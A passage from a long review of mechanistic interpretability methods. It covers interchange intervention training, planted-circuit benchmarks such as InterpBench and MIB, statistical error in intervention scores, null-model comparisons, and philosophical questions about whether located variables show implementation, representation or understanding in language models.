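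Both arrangements make a real variable appear to fail the effect demand, and researchers can check for both by intervening on groups of components. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three, so trying every group isn't practical. A researcher can instead start with everything that might carry the variable and remove components one by one, as Wu and colleagues did, or use probes to find sites that encode the same information. Until someone has tested groups in one of these ways, a negative result from a single site rules out little.

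### Chains that break

A researcher who finds that A affects B and that B affects C may mistakenly infer that A affects C through B. Mueller warned that causal dependence in neural networks is generally not transitive.

A model might add an English translation whenever a text isn't in English, and have an internal state, B, that records whether the language is English, French or German. Replacing a French text with a German one changes B from French to German. Copying B from an English run into the French run changes it from French to English and stops the translation. Both causal links are real, but they involve different changes to B, and replacing French with German has no effect on whether the model translates.

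To expose the break, the researcher has to carry the same change through the whole chain by copying B's value from the German run into the French run and checking the output. Path patching does this if the sender's new value determines what reaches the receiver and the final score measures the result. A longer circuit assembled from separately tested links also needs an end-to-end test. If that test fails, A may still affect B, but it doesn't affect the output through B for this pair of inputs.

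A chain can also break because two routes cancel. If we describe the state (d, m) by its coordinates along v and w, the variable affects the v coordinate, which affects the output, while the w coordinate always cancels that effect. The swap along v then interrupts one of two real routes, so what looked like a false positive looks like the discovery of a hidden cause. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the two descriptions are equivalent. They prefer the first for language models because their results suggest that every MLP between two communicating components probably contains such a direction, and they find it implausible that all these MLPs carry the variable in two parts that cancel exactly. The swap gives the same result under both descriptions, so choosing between them requires other evidence about which directions the network uses.

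## Checking the tests: planted algorithms, error estimates and new inputs

Swaps can produce both false positives and false negatives. Researchers can't count these errors on an ordinary trained network because they don't know the right answer. They have therefore checked the tests by running them on networks with a known algorithm inside, calculating how far a score could be off by chance, and testing whether a variable found on one set of inputs predicts what the network does on another.

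### Training an algorithm into a network

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turned the interchange intervention from a test into a training method. In interchange intervention training (IIT), the researcher first decides which units should carry a variable. The researcher then makes the same swap in the algorithm and in the network, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce

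Σ Loss(algorithm's answer after the swap, network's answer after the swap)

summed over pairs of base and source inputs. DAS also reduces disagreement after swaps, but it adjusts the alignment map and leaves the network alone, whereas IIT fixes the map and changes the network. If the loss reaches zero on every pair, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

Their smallest example is a network that decides whether two inputs are both 1:

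- h1 = 0.45·x1 + 0.05·x2
- h2 = 0.05·x1 + 0.5·x2

The network answers "true" if h1 + h2 exceeds 1, which is correct for all four inputs. Suppose we want h1 to carry the first input and h2 the second. If the base input is 0, 1 and the source input is 1, 0, replacing the base's h1 with the source's should produce "true", but the sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 and the network answers "false". Six of the 32 swaps fail, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 81.25%. One step of interchange intervention training (IIT) raises the 0.45 to about 0.50 and the 0.5 to about 0.55, and slightly changes the output unit. All 32 swaps then give the intended answer, and the network's ordinary answers stay the same.

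On a harder task, the input is a grid of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit determines which of the others is the answer: 0 to 3 means the top right, 4 to 6 the bottom left, and 7 to 9 the bottom right. The training images leave out certain digits in certain positions, and the test images include those combinations. The candidate algorithm has one variable for each digit's identity.

| Training | Correct on new images | IIA on training images | IIA on new images |
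|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 88.80% | 20.60% |
| IIT, swaps within one position | 0.09% | 99.47% | 16.88% |
| IIT, swaps between positions too | 93.93% | 99.00% | 94.85% |

The middle row shows that a planted algorithm can fail on new inputs even when training succeeds almost perfectly by its own measure. The variables worked for digits in unfamiliar positions only when Geiger and colleagues also copied activations between positions, which taught the network to represent a digit the same way wherever it appeared.

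They also used IIT on the language inference task in which BERT had only partly represented the relations between phrases. IIT brought both accuracy and IIA close to 100%. Training on extra examples, made by exchanging phrases between sentences, gave perfect accuracy, but IIA stayed very low. So the extra examples fixed BERT's behaviour without making it represent the variable in the location the researchers tested.

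### Compiled transformers and their trained copies

A researcher can also write the algorithm directly into the weights. *Tracr* (2023) introduces a compiler that turns a human-readable program into a transformer without any training. The program determines what every component does, so a researcher can run an interpretability method on the transformer and check its findings against the program.

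But compiled transformers are poor substitutes for trained ones. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out that most of the weights and activations in compiled transformers are zero and that each feature has its own direction. This may explain why ACDC did better on two tiny compiled transformers when it patched in zeros than when it patched in activations from other inputs. An idle component in a compiled network naturally outputs zero, which need not be true in a trained network.

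Gupta and colleagues therefore used IIT to train more realistic copies of compiled transformers, but plain IIT turned out to have a gap. It only ever swaps units that stand for a variable, so the other units can do as they like. Suppose the algorithm computes V = 3x and outputs V + 2, and a network has three units:

- n1 = 3x, which stands for V
- n2 = x
- n3 = −x

The network outputs n1 + n2 + n3 + 2. With x = 1 in the base and x = 2 in the source, swapping n1 gives 6 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 8, as the algorithm predicts, and every other swap of n1 also matches the algorithm. But swapping n2 alone changes the output from 5 to 6, although the algorithm has no variable corresponding to n2.

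Gupta and colleagues' IIT networks all had an IIA of 100% on held-out examples, but swapping components outside the planted circuit often changed the answer. A perfect IIA for the named variables therefore doesn't show that the rest of the network has no effect on the answer. Gupta and colleagues fixed this with strict IIT, which also swaps the unassigned components and penalises any change in the answer.

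Their benchmark, InterpBench, contains 86 transformers made in this way. In 85 of them the algorithm comes from a compiled transformer, and the last has a simplified version of the IOI circuit. In a strict IIT network that they examined, the weights were distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network. But replacing some components outside the circuit with zeros affected the answer. Gupta and colleagues take this as a possible sign that the planted circuits are not entirely accurate, though it also fits the common view that zeros are an unreliable replacement.

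### Marking the search methods

On 16 of these models, Gupta and colleagues compared ACDC with other methods for finding circuits. Subnetwork probing learns a mask that switches components off. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of each patch from gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a very small change, instead of running every patch separately. A variant averages the gradients at several points between the original activation and its replacement.

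Each method's score was its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit above a randomly chosen one from outside it. ACDC scored significantly higher than subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), and a randomly drawn ACDC score beat a randomly drawn subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. The two had seemed about equally good in earlier comparisons, which relied mostly on circuits that people had found by hand. Plain edge attribution patching did poorly, but the variant with averaged gradients did not differ significantly from ACDC. On one model, every method except plain edge attribution patching beat ACDC.

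Running the patches is a good way to recover a planted circuit, though a careful approximation can do about as well. The study didn't test alignment methods such as DAS, because its planted variables occupy whole attention heads and MLPs.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) is a benchmark for both kinds of method, with four tasks and five models. One part ranks methods for finding circuits. Each method is used to produce circuits of increasing size, and its score is the area under the curve of how faithfully those circuits reproduce the model's behaviour. Methods based on attribution or learned masks did best. The other part ranks methods for locating variables, and DAS came first. Sparse autoencoders, which learn features without being told which variable to look for, did no better than the model's ordinary units.

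DAS has an advantage in this contest. As *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains, the score for a variable depends on whether intervening on it changes the model's behaviour in the expected way, and DAS is trained to produce that change. A high score therefore shows that a method can control the model through the variable, but not that the model was already using that variable. In the shared task, an open competition on the same benchmark, entries that used non-linear functions located variables substantially better than earlier methods. Some of this improvement could come from the flexibility of those functions, since flexible maps can align even untrained networks with an algorithm.

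### From planted algorithms to ordinary ones

Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case check. They argue that a method that can't find the circuit in a tiny network with one task won't find one in a large language model. But the gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they trained the models until every swap matched, and this may be why the gradient-based methods struggled. If so, those methods failed because of how the researchers planted the circuit, and they might do better on an ordinary network.

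A method's success on planted networks is even harder to generalize to ordinarily trained ones. In a planted network, the designer chooses a location for each variable, usually a whole component, and no other task uses that location. Ordinary training may spread a variable over many components or never create it. A benchmark of planted variables also guarantees that the correct hypothesis is among the candidates, whereas a researcher studying a language model may be testing only wrong ones.

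Researchers can measure how often a method detects a variable by testing it on networks in which they planted one. To measure how often the method falsely detects a variable, they also need networks that lack it.

### Which swaps the score averages over

An IIA is an average over pairs of inputs, so its value depends on which pairs are included. Geiger and colleagues define it over every possible pair, which is feasible for the sixteen inputs of the XNOR circuit. For a language model, researchers have to estimate it from a sample of pairs.

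The little network for "both inputs are 1" shows how much the choice of pairs can matter. Before the training step, its IIA was 81.25% over all 32 swaps. The algorithm predicts a changed answer for only eight of them, and the network gets four of those right. Testing only those eight swaps would give an IIA of 50% for the same network and alignment map.

Chance adds a further error even when everyone agrees on which pairs count. If a researcher draws n swaps at random, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is within

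√(log(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true value. With 1,000 swaps and δ = 0.05, this is 4.3 percentage points, so an observed IIA of 90% is compatible with anything from about 86% to 94%. Guaranteeing an error of at most one point would take about 18,400 swaps. More specialised formulas give narrower ranges for yes-or-no results.

These calculations assume that the researcher fixed n in advance. People often watch the score as it comes in and stop when it seems convincing, which makes them more likely to report a score that is high by chance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes confidence sequences, which give a range after every swap, and the confidence level applies to all the ranges together. In the simplest version, the range is wider than it would be with a fixed n, at about 9.5 points either side of the score after 1,000 swaps.

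A better version works like a series of bets. For each possible true value m, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the average result will differ from m. If m is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. Any m for which the gambler reaches 20 units can therefore be ruled out. Wrong values are ruled out quickly when the results are nearly all alike.

Asiaee tried this on a network that recognises handwritten digits, together with simplified versions that kept only some of the 512 units in one layer. One version kept the 256 units whose activations varied most. When each of these units had a 10% chance of being swapped, the simplified and full networks agreed in 99.0% of cases. The betting method needed 64 swaps to establish that agreement was at least 90%, compared with 1,141 for the simpler method. Raising the chance of a swap to 50% reduced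 agreement to 68.9%, although the network and the explanation were unchanged. A score such as 99% therefore means little without a description of the swaps used.

In a second experiment, Asiaee patched circuits of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The circuits restored between 95.9% and 97.2% of the model's preference for the right name, and after 2,000 trials the betting method gave an error of about half a point. Three heads restored nearly as much as thirteen. But denoising needs to restore only a cross-section of a circuit, so the three-head estimate, however precise, doesn't show whether the other ten heads matter. Asiaee says more generally that the method estimates a quantity from limited data, and leaves open whether that quantity captures the causal structure the researcher cares about.

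Searching many sites can also mislead, because the best score may be high by chance. Suppose a researcher looks for B1 at 100 sites, none of which has any influence, and draws a separate random sample of 100 swaps for each. Every site has a true IIA of 50%, but the best will typically score about 62%. Asiaee recommends correcting for the number of comparisons, for example by dividing δ by the number of sites.

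### Comparing a result with a null case

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a famous demonstration of this error. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scan with the usual methods. They found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested so many spots that some passed by chance.

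Correcting for the number of tests removes that kind of false discovery. It doesn't help if the result is well above chance for a dull reason, such as information that was already present in the input. The paper therefore turns the comparison with an untrained network into a statistical test that uses many null networks, which lack the mechanism in question. If B is the number of null networks, the p-value is

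p = (1 + number of null networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 null networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If two of them match or beat the real network, p is 3/21, or about 0.14.

In the paper's own experiments, linear probes recovered the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of BERT with accuracy far above chance. Yet no layer differed significantly from the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly from their random counterparts. Random guessing would have been the wrong comparison in both cases, because random layers preserve much of the information.

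The right null network depends on the claim being tested. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the states of a small Pythia model. The researchers randomised the layers but kept the trained vectors for each token, and those vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the model, while the trained layers slightly improved it. A completely random network would not have shown that most of the geographic information was already in the token vectors. Other options include randomising a single layer, using a checkpoint from early in training, or shuffling the labels.

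None of these comparisons can be used to choose between two explanations that both beat the null. The paper calls this a separate failure from estimation error and says better estimates of uncertainty can't fix it.

### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu make a related complaint about how researchers report their results. A patch effect or an IIA score measures the result of an intervention. To conclude that a particular mechanism produced that result, we need further assumptions, such as that the search for an alignment map found a real correspondence and not an artefact.

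In their May 2026 audit, one person read ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None of the papers had a section on its assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Three checked how sensitive their results were, but none included a test that could have shown an assumption to be false. Five papers treated a score as support for a causal claim without separating the two questions, three did so with caveats, and two, both critiques of existing methods, kept the questions clearly apart.

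In a larger audit, two coders reviewed 30 papers and again found none with a dedicated section. Between 19 and 26 of the papers used a score in place of the missing assumptions, depending on how strictly Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements.

The larger audit is weaker evidence than its size suggests because its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract is unlikely to show whether a paper has a section on assumptions. The coders also agreed little on how fully papers disclosed their assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The ten-paper audit is better evidence because its coder searched the main text. Although small, it shows that the omission occurs in some of the field's best-known work, including the IOI study and the Alpaca study.

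### Predicting mistakes on new inputs

The checks so far concern inputs that researchers have already tested. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If changing an internal state makes the model refuse, this supports a claim about the conditions tested, but not about new ways of tricking the model. Researchers can measure whether a finding carries over to new inputs.

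Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, did this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They located variables on one set of inputs and used them to predict whether the model would answer correctly on another. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, works roughly like this for the IOI task:

1. On prompts that the model gets right, use DAS to find the part of its state that carries the position of the name it should output, first or second.
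2. Run the model on a new prompt and record that part of the state.
3. Copy it into runs on several of the earlier prompts.
4. Measure how often the model then outputs the name in the matching position.
5. If it nearly always does, predict that its answer to the new prompt is correct.

The expected position can come from the model's own answer to the new prompt, so nobody has to know the right answer in advance.

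They compared this with the model's confidence (the probability it gives its own answer) and with probes trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. The tests used equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The AUC is the probability that a method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.

There were five tasks. Besides IOI, they included the price comparison from the Alpaca study, facts about named entities (RAVEL), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and a test of following instructions (UnlearnHP). For each, the team made two changes to the prompts that lowered the model's accuracy without changing the task. The results for four of the ten changes illustrate the range:

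| Change | Best confidence score | Probe at the last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: lira sign for dollar sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| IOI: names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| MMLU: added distractor | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP: rephrased prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation performed best on eight of the ten changes and improved the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods. It had this advantage only on new kinds of input. On familiar price prompts, the ordinary probe did better (0.955 against 0.907), but it lost nearly all its ability to predict when the currency sign changed.

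The method worked best where Huang and colleagues had a full candidate algorithm. Their candidate for MMLU was very incomplete, because the benchmark's subjects range from law to algebra and share little except the multiple-choice format. Confidence did slightly better than the method on familiar MMLU questions (0.810 against 0.785). The lead on rephrased UnlearnHP prompts was smaller than the variation between runs.

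Counterfactual simulation uses a located variable and makes swaps, while the other methods do neither. To separate the two effects, we can compare probes trained on the variable's part of the state with probes trained on the rest. Probes on the variable's part predicted better for seven of the ten changes. For IOI with foreign names, they scored 0.806, compared with 0.541 for probes on the rest. But for IOI with rephrased sentences they did worse, scoring 0.665 against 0.749. So the location helps in most cases, though not reliably, and much of the success on IOI seems to come from the swaps.

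Sites with a higher IIA generally predicted correctness better on new inputs, but this pattern broke down as IIA approached 100%. Some sites in early layers had a high IIA and still predicted poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not it then answers correctly. Poor prediction therefore doesn't prove that a variable is spurious, since the mistake may happen at a later step. Between two sites with a similar IIA, Huang and colleagues would prefer the one that predicts better.

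### What prediction can separate

Predicting the network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs could help distinguish a variable that the network uses from one that a flexible map supplies. If the network uses the variable, an input that corrupts the variable should tend to corrupt the answer too. A flexible map is learned from a limited set of inputs, so its errors on other inputs need not match the network's. The non-linear maps that aligned untrained Pythia models with the IOI algorithm failed on test prompts with new names, so they would have been little use for prediction.

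However, a flexible map could predict the network's mistakes even if the network never used the variable. If the map learned to solve the whole task from a record of the input, and its solution also worked on new inputs, comparing its answers with the network's would reveal every mistake. To rule this out, the researcher can take the expected value from the input instead of from the network's answer. Such a map's value would then always match the expected value, whether the network was right or wrong, and so would not predict mistakes. Huang and colleagues located their variables with DAS, which leaves much less room for this problem than a non-linear map does. Their results don't show how a non-linear map would have performed.

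A variable that passes the tests may not be the only one that does. The made-up XOR network from earlier fits two incompatible algorithms, one with the variables "A or B" and "not both", the other with "A and not B" and "B and not A". Suppose some disturbance silences the unit h1 on the input 1, 0. Both second-layer units are then 0, and the network wrongly outputs 0. "A or B" in the first algorithm and "A and not B" in the second are both 0 when they should be 1. Either variable could be used to predict the mistake, so this success gives no reason to prefer one algorithm to the other. A disturbance that silenced only the second-layer unit for "A or B" would distinguish the algorithms, because "A and not B" would still have the right value when the network failed.

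## From a confirmed variable to implementation, representation and thought

Suppose a variable such as B2 passes every test. Swaps change the answer as predicted, controls rule out a flexible map as the source of the score, and the variable predicts mistakes on new inputs. Someone who concludes that the network thinks instead of looking up answers still relies on five further claims:

1. Implementation: the network carries out the algorithm that the variable belongs to.
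2. Representation: the state that carries the variable stands for something, such as two faces having the same expression.
3. Structure: one internal cause lies behind all the answers that the variable should explain.
4. Reality: the variable belongs to the network and not only to the researcher's description of it.
5. Thought: a system that works in this way thinks.

### Computation in a rock

In 1967, the philosopher Hilary Putnam held that a physical system implements a computation if we can map its states to the computation's states so that changes in one match changes in the other. Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this requirement makes implementation trivial, because almost any system then implements any computation.

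A rock warming in the sun illustrates the problem. On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the XNOR circuit goes through three stages: the input, then B1 = 0 and B2 = 1, then C = 0. The rock's temperature rises from noon to 12:01 and again by 12:02. If we map its temperatures at these three times to the circuit's stages in order, each stage leads to the next in the rock as it does in the circuit. Under this map, the rock has "computed" that the two pairs show different relations, and under another map it has computed something else.

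The map covers only what the rock did, not what it would have done on the input 1, 1, 1, 1. The rock also has no part that corresponds to B2, so nobody could change B2 in it while leaving B1 alone.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 by building such parts into the definition. He described computations as combinatorial state automata, in which each state is a list of values instead of a single label. A system implements such an automaton only if it has a part for each item on the list and the parts affect one another as the items do. To implement the XNOR circuit, a system needs one part for B1, another for B2, and a third that responds correctly to all four combinations of the two.

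The rock fails this requirement, and so does the sixteen-row lookup table. The table gives the right answer for every possible input, and we can label each row with its values of B1 and B2. If a state could be a single label, the table would count as implementing the circuit. Chalmers's definition excludes it because the active row has no separate parts for B1 and B2 that could change independently.

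But the reply depends on what counts as a part. Relabelling the rows gave the table something that behaved like a separate B1 and B2, and Sutter and colleagues proved that a flexible enough map can do the same for almost any network that solves the task. Geiger and colleagues call this "an even stronger triviality argument" than the earlier ones. We could block this argument by requiring each part to be a separate group of units, as in the hand-built network, but trained networks rarely keep their variables in separate groups of units.

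### Abstraction as a condition for implementation

Geiger and colleagues propose the principle "no computation without abstraction", according to which a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system, after a one-to-one rewriting of the system's state if necessary. They present this condition as necessary and mention two ways to strengthen it. One is to restrict which parts of a system may carry variables. The other is to require that the parts also represent the right things, a view Jerry Fodor summed up as "no computation without representation".

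For a single task with exact boundaries, Geiger and colleagues are inclined to treat abstraction as sufficient too. Interventions on the variables show what would have happened if things had been different and let a researcher control the output. They say it is hard to imagine what more anyone could demand.

The sixteen-input version of hierarchical equality is a good test of this position because its full set of inputs is known. If we allow relabelling, the lookup table and the hand-built network implement the same algorithm equally well, and no further inputs exist that could separate them. This is difficult to accept, because the two still work differently and would respond differently to damage. Changing one stored answer in the table affects a single input, whereas every unit in the hand-built network's hidden layers is active for several inputs.

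Most tasks that interest researchers have no such boundaries. Nobody can list every text that a model might have to summarise, and researchers see only a small sample of what a model does. Geiger and colleagues therefore want an explanation to predict behaviour on inputs that nobody has tried.

Their example is a child who solves hierarchical equality with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. We suppose she does it the way the XNOR circuit does. She can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If we're right, she should be able to solve the task with shapes and arrows, because she only has to treat the arrows as values of A3 and A4. If she can't, her B2 represented at best sameness within a narrower range, such as faces, rather than sameness in general.

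This prediction works only if the child's own processing sends the arrows to whatever state carries B2. A map that joins unrelated parts of a system's state gives no reason to expect that. Geiger and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason to prefer linear maps in neural networks, and add that the right restriction may differ between networks and brains.

Generalisation is a better standard than the mere existence of a map, but it comes in degrees. A child might succeed with arrows and fail with musical notes. We would then have to specify the range of inputs over which she carries out the algorithm, and a researcher studying a network has to do the same.

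### When a variable represents something

We naturally describe B2 as standing for a fact, namely that the two faces have the same expression. Jacqueline Harding proposed criteria for such claims in 2023. As Geiger and colleagues summarise them, a state R represents a property P, in the context of a task, if it meets three conditions:

- Information: R carries information about P.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform the task.
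- Misrepresentation: R can represent P wrongly.

Let A1 and A2 stand for two shapes and A3 and A4 for two faces, with 1 for a smile and 0 for a frown. B2 is 1 exactly when the expressions match, so it carries information about sameness, which the circuit uses to compute C. If the shapes match and both faces are smiling, the right answer is "yes". Setting B2 to 0 makes it misrepresent the faces. B1 is still 1, so the circuit answers "no", as if the expressions differed.

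In a neural network, a probe can test whether an internal state meets the information condition, and a swap can test whether the network uses that state. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a swap that tests for misrepresentation. The researcher takes the state produced by an input that has the property, copies it into the model's run on the present input, and checks whether the model becomes more likely to treat the present input as having the property.

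This makes misrepresentation easy to produce, since a researcher can overwrite any state. But the new value is an error, rather than just a different signal, only if the state has the function of indicating sameness. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, cite an argument by Mollo and Millière that training gives internal states such functions because it selects them for their effects. Mistakes that occur without any intervention are better evidence of misrepresentation. If a network classifies a dim smile as a frown, so that B2 becomes 0 and the answer is wrong in the predicted way, the state has misrepresented the faces during normal operation.

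The criteria also leave open which property a state represents. When every face either smiles or frowns, B2 is 1 if the expressions match, but it is also 1 if the number of smiles is even. It carries information about both properties, and whenever its value is wrong about one, it is wrong about the other. A third expression, such as surprise, can separate them. A surprised face and a frowning face have different expressions but contain zero smiles, an even number. For this pair, B2 should be 0 if it represents sameness and 1 if it represents evenness.

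Geiger and colleagues hold that even M*, the circuit that computes B1 and never uses it, meets all three conditions if we count a complicated rewriting of its rules as setting B1. So the conditions can't make up for a map that is too permissive. Using them also requires assuming that the system's inputs and outputs already have meanings. That assumption is fairly safe for a child looking at faces, but some critics reject it for language models that have processed only text.

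### The Othello experiment

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that language models represent the world. They rely on a well-known case of a tested representation in a language model, which involves the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

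Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves such as F5, D6, C3, without describing the rules or the board. It learned to produce legal moves reliably, even in games that began with an opening they had left out of its training data. They trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong 1.7% of the time.

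Goldstein and Levinstein point out that this result alone doesn't show that the model represents the board. Its activations might only record the list of moves, and a probe that had learned the rules could work out the board from that list. So Li and colleagues changed the activations to turn a disc from black to white. The model then produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. Goldstein and Levinstein take results of this kind as strong evidence that the model itself uses the representation.

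The experiment also provides evidence on whether the variables interact. Whether a move is legal depends on the combination of squares along a line, so the same change to one disc should allow different moves on different boards. A lookup table of games would have no single place where changing one disc had these effects.

Later work both strengthened and limited the finding. Neel Nanda and others found that linear probes could read the board if they were trained to label pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. They also noticed that the model seemed to rely less on its board in the last moves of a game, possibly because simpler rules were enough by then. Beckmann and Queloz found that the directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, in a pattern like the grid of the board. This is much weaker evidence than the intervention, because they didn't test whether the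 model uses the pattern, and Li and colleagues had seen a fainter version of it when they trained probes on random projections of the moves.

Goldstein and Levinstein don't infer from this that language models have minds, because they think beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act in pursuit of goals. They think the behaviour of language models in games suggests such dispositions but doesn't establish them.

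### One cause behind related answers

A network may behave as if it followed a rule even though nothing inside it corresponds to that rule. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes a network that tells cats from dogs. Its answers fit the rule that animals with pointed ears are cats, but may fit the rule that animals with slitted pupils are cats equally well. The philosopher W. V. Quine raised this problem in 1970 against Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers tacitly know the grammar of their language. Many sets of rules describe what a speaker says, so something has to determine which set guides the speaker.

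Martin Davies's main condition for tacit knowledge of a rule, proposed in 1990, is that the inputs covered by the rule reach their outputs through the same component, which he called a causal common factor. Budding illustrates this with a network that completes sentences about landmarks. In one version, the network uses one component to complete every sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris", whatever the wording. In another, it has memorised each sentence with its answer. The two versions give the same answers, but changing the component in the first affects every sentence about the Eiffel Tower, whereas changing one stored pair in the second affects only that sentence.

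The two systems for hierarchical equality show this contrast. In the hand-built network, holding the two units for B1 at 1 and 0, their values when the first object is 1 and the second is 0, changes the answer for all eight inputs whose first pair matches and for none of the eight whose first pair differs. In the lookup table, changing what one row stores affects only one input. Reversing the table's output unit would reverse all sixteen answers, but it would give us no evidence about B1. For that, a change has to alter the answers for the right inputs and leave the others as they were.

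To test Davies's requirement with a swap, a researcher should use two prompts that ask for different things. Suppose both ask for a city, and copying a state from "The Brandenburg Gate is in the city of" into "To see the Eiffel Tower, go to" changes the answer from Paris to Berlin. A common factor would have this effect, but so would a lookup table if the researcher had replaced the whole active row. The two cases give different answers if the source stays the same but the base prompt is "The language spoken around the Eiffel Tower is". If the copied state carries the landmark, the model should now answer "German", which is the right answer to neither prompt, while a replaced row would give "Berlin".

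The researcher should repeat this with many phrasings, always using the same site and the same simple map. A map that could relabel rows would let the table pass the test. Some questions should have answers that don't change, such as whether the landmark is in Europe.

Budding relies instead on edits that Meng and colleagues made to the weights of one layer. Changing the city that a model associates with the Eiffel Tower also changed its answers to paraphrased questions, and mostly left unrelated facts alone. Budding calls this compelling but preliminary, partly because the edits sometimes failed to spread or affected other facts, and because Peter Hase and colleagues found that edits in other places worked about as well. An edit may also create a common cause for answers that previously had separate causes. A swap doesn't change the weights, so a positive result from one would be better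 evidence about the original network.

Davies thought that neural networks couldn't meet his conditions. He required all inputs of one kind to share an identical property that starts the same process, and a network's activations for "coffee" differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replaces identity with closeness, because language models give related inputs similar activations. This is reasonable, since slightly different activations can have the same effect on later layers. But they may also be processed differently, so swapping activations is still necessary to test for a common process. Some philosophers also object to calling such a structure knowledge, because a system could have it without the concepts needed to state the rule.

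### Whether the variable is real

Much of this research takes an interventionist view of causes, which draws on the philosopher James Woodward. Millière and Buckner state that X directly causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while all other variables stay fixed. If we apply the same test to whether a variable is real, B1 is real when changing it has dependable effects, whether it occupies a single unit or a direction that thousands of units share.

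This view accepts too much, since the B1 we produced by relabelling a lookup table also supports dependable manipulation. Geiger and colleagues note that philosophers disagree on whether a manipulation has to be feasible or only possible in principle. Requiring feasibility would exclude the map in Sutter and colleagues' proof, because nobody could write out an entry for every pair of texts, but it wouldn't exclude the relabelled table, which has only sixteen rows.

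Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a trained network already contains an explanation of what it does, which researchers can discover. This explanation, which they call the ur-explanation, consists of the network's own steps from input to output. A researcher's account is faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer, so matching outputs isn't enough. They contrast such an account with one that only makes the network easier to predict, using entities that may not exist in it.

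This standard is stricter than requiring perfect interchange intervention accuracy. In the made-up XOR network, both candidate algorithms had a perfect score, but one described only the first layer and the other only the second. A description of both layers is more faithful than either. But comparing a variable with a layer's activations still requires an alignment map, so the standard doesn't settle which maps to allow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that the ur-explanation is unique, but the cross-reference to their argument is broken in the published paper, and the main text doesn't give an argument.

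They nevertheless accept that the best explanation depends partly on the investigator. Someone who wants rough control over a model needs less detail than someone who has to guarantee its safety, and people also start with different concepts. An investigator can choose to ask about B1 rather than the exact difference between x1 and x2, but once the investigator has fixed the variable, the site and the permitted maps, the network determines the result of the swap. So it doesn't follow that variables exist only in the investigator's description.

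On this reading, the variables of both XOR candidates are real, each in its own layer, and it would be wrong to claim that the network works by one set alone. The relabelled table is a harder case for realism, because its rows can be labelled to give either the XNOR circuit's variables or the regrouped circuit's, and the table provides no reason to prefer either labelling. The evidence that a variable is real is therefore strongest when the variable passes the test with a map that the researcher had independent reasons to choose, and rival variables fail with maps of the same kind.

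### Verdicts on Block's machine

Millière and Buckner, who proposed Block's machine as the null hypothesis about language models, argue that memorisation alone can't account for everything these models do. They add that ruling it out doesn't show what does explain the models' behaviour, and that test scores can't settle the question. A model may pass a test about other people's false beliefs by piecing together patterns from its training data, where a person might work out what someone else thinks. In 2023, Ullman found that language models did significantly worse on such tests when he made small changes that left the required inference the same.

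Millière and Buckner therefore look to interventions on internal states. One of their examples is the induction head, an attention head that continues patterns it finds in the prompt. Given "the cat sat on the mat. The cat", it finds the earlier "cat", attends to the word that followed it and makes "sat" more likely. This is a kind of retrieval, but the head retrieves from the prompt, whereas Block's machine retrieves replies that its programmers fixed before the conversation began.

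Beckmann and Queloz go further and call the sceptical picture of language models as approximations of Blockhead "increasingly untenable". They take understanding something to mean grasping how its aspects connect, and on that basis they distinguish three kinds of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding if it uses one internal feature for many descriptions of the same thing. It understands the state of the world if it links such features into facts and keeps track of changes, as Othello-GPT does with its board. It has principled understanding if it replaces memorised facts with a compact rule that covers them.

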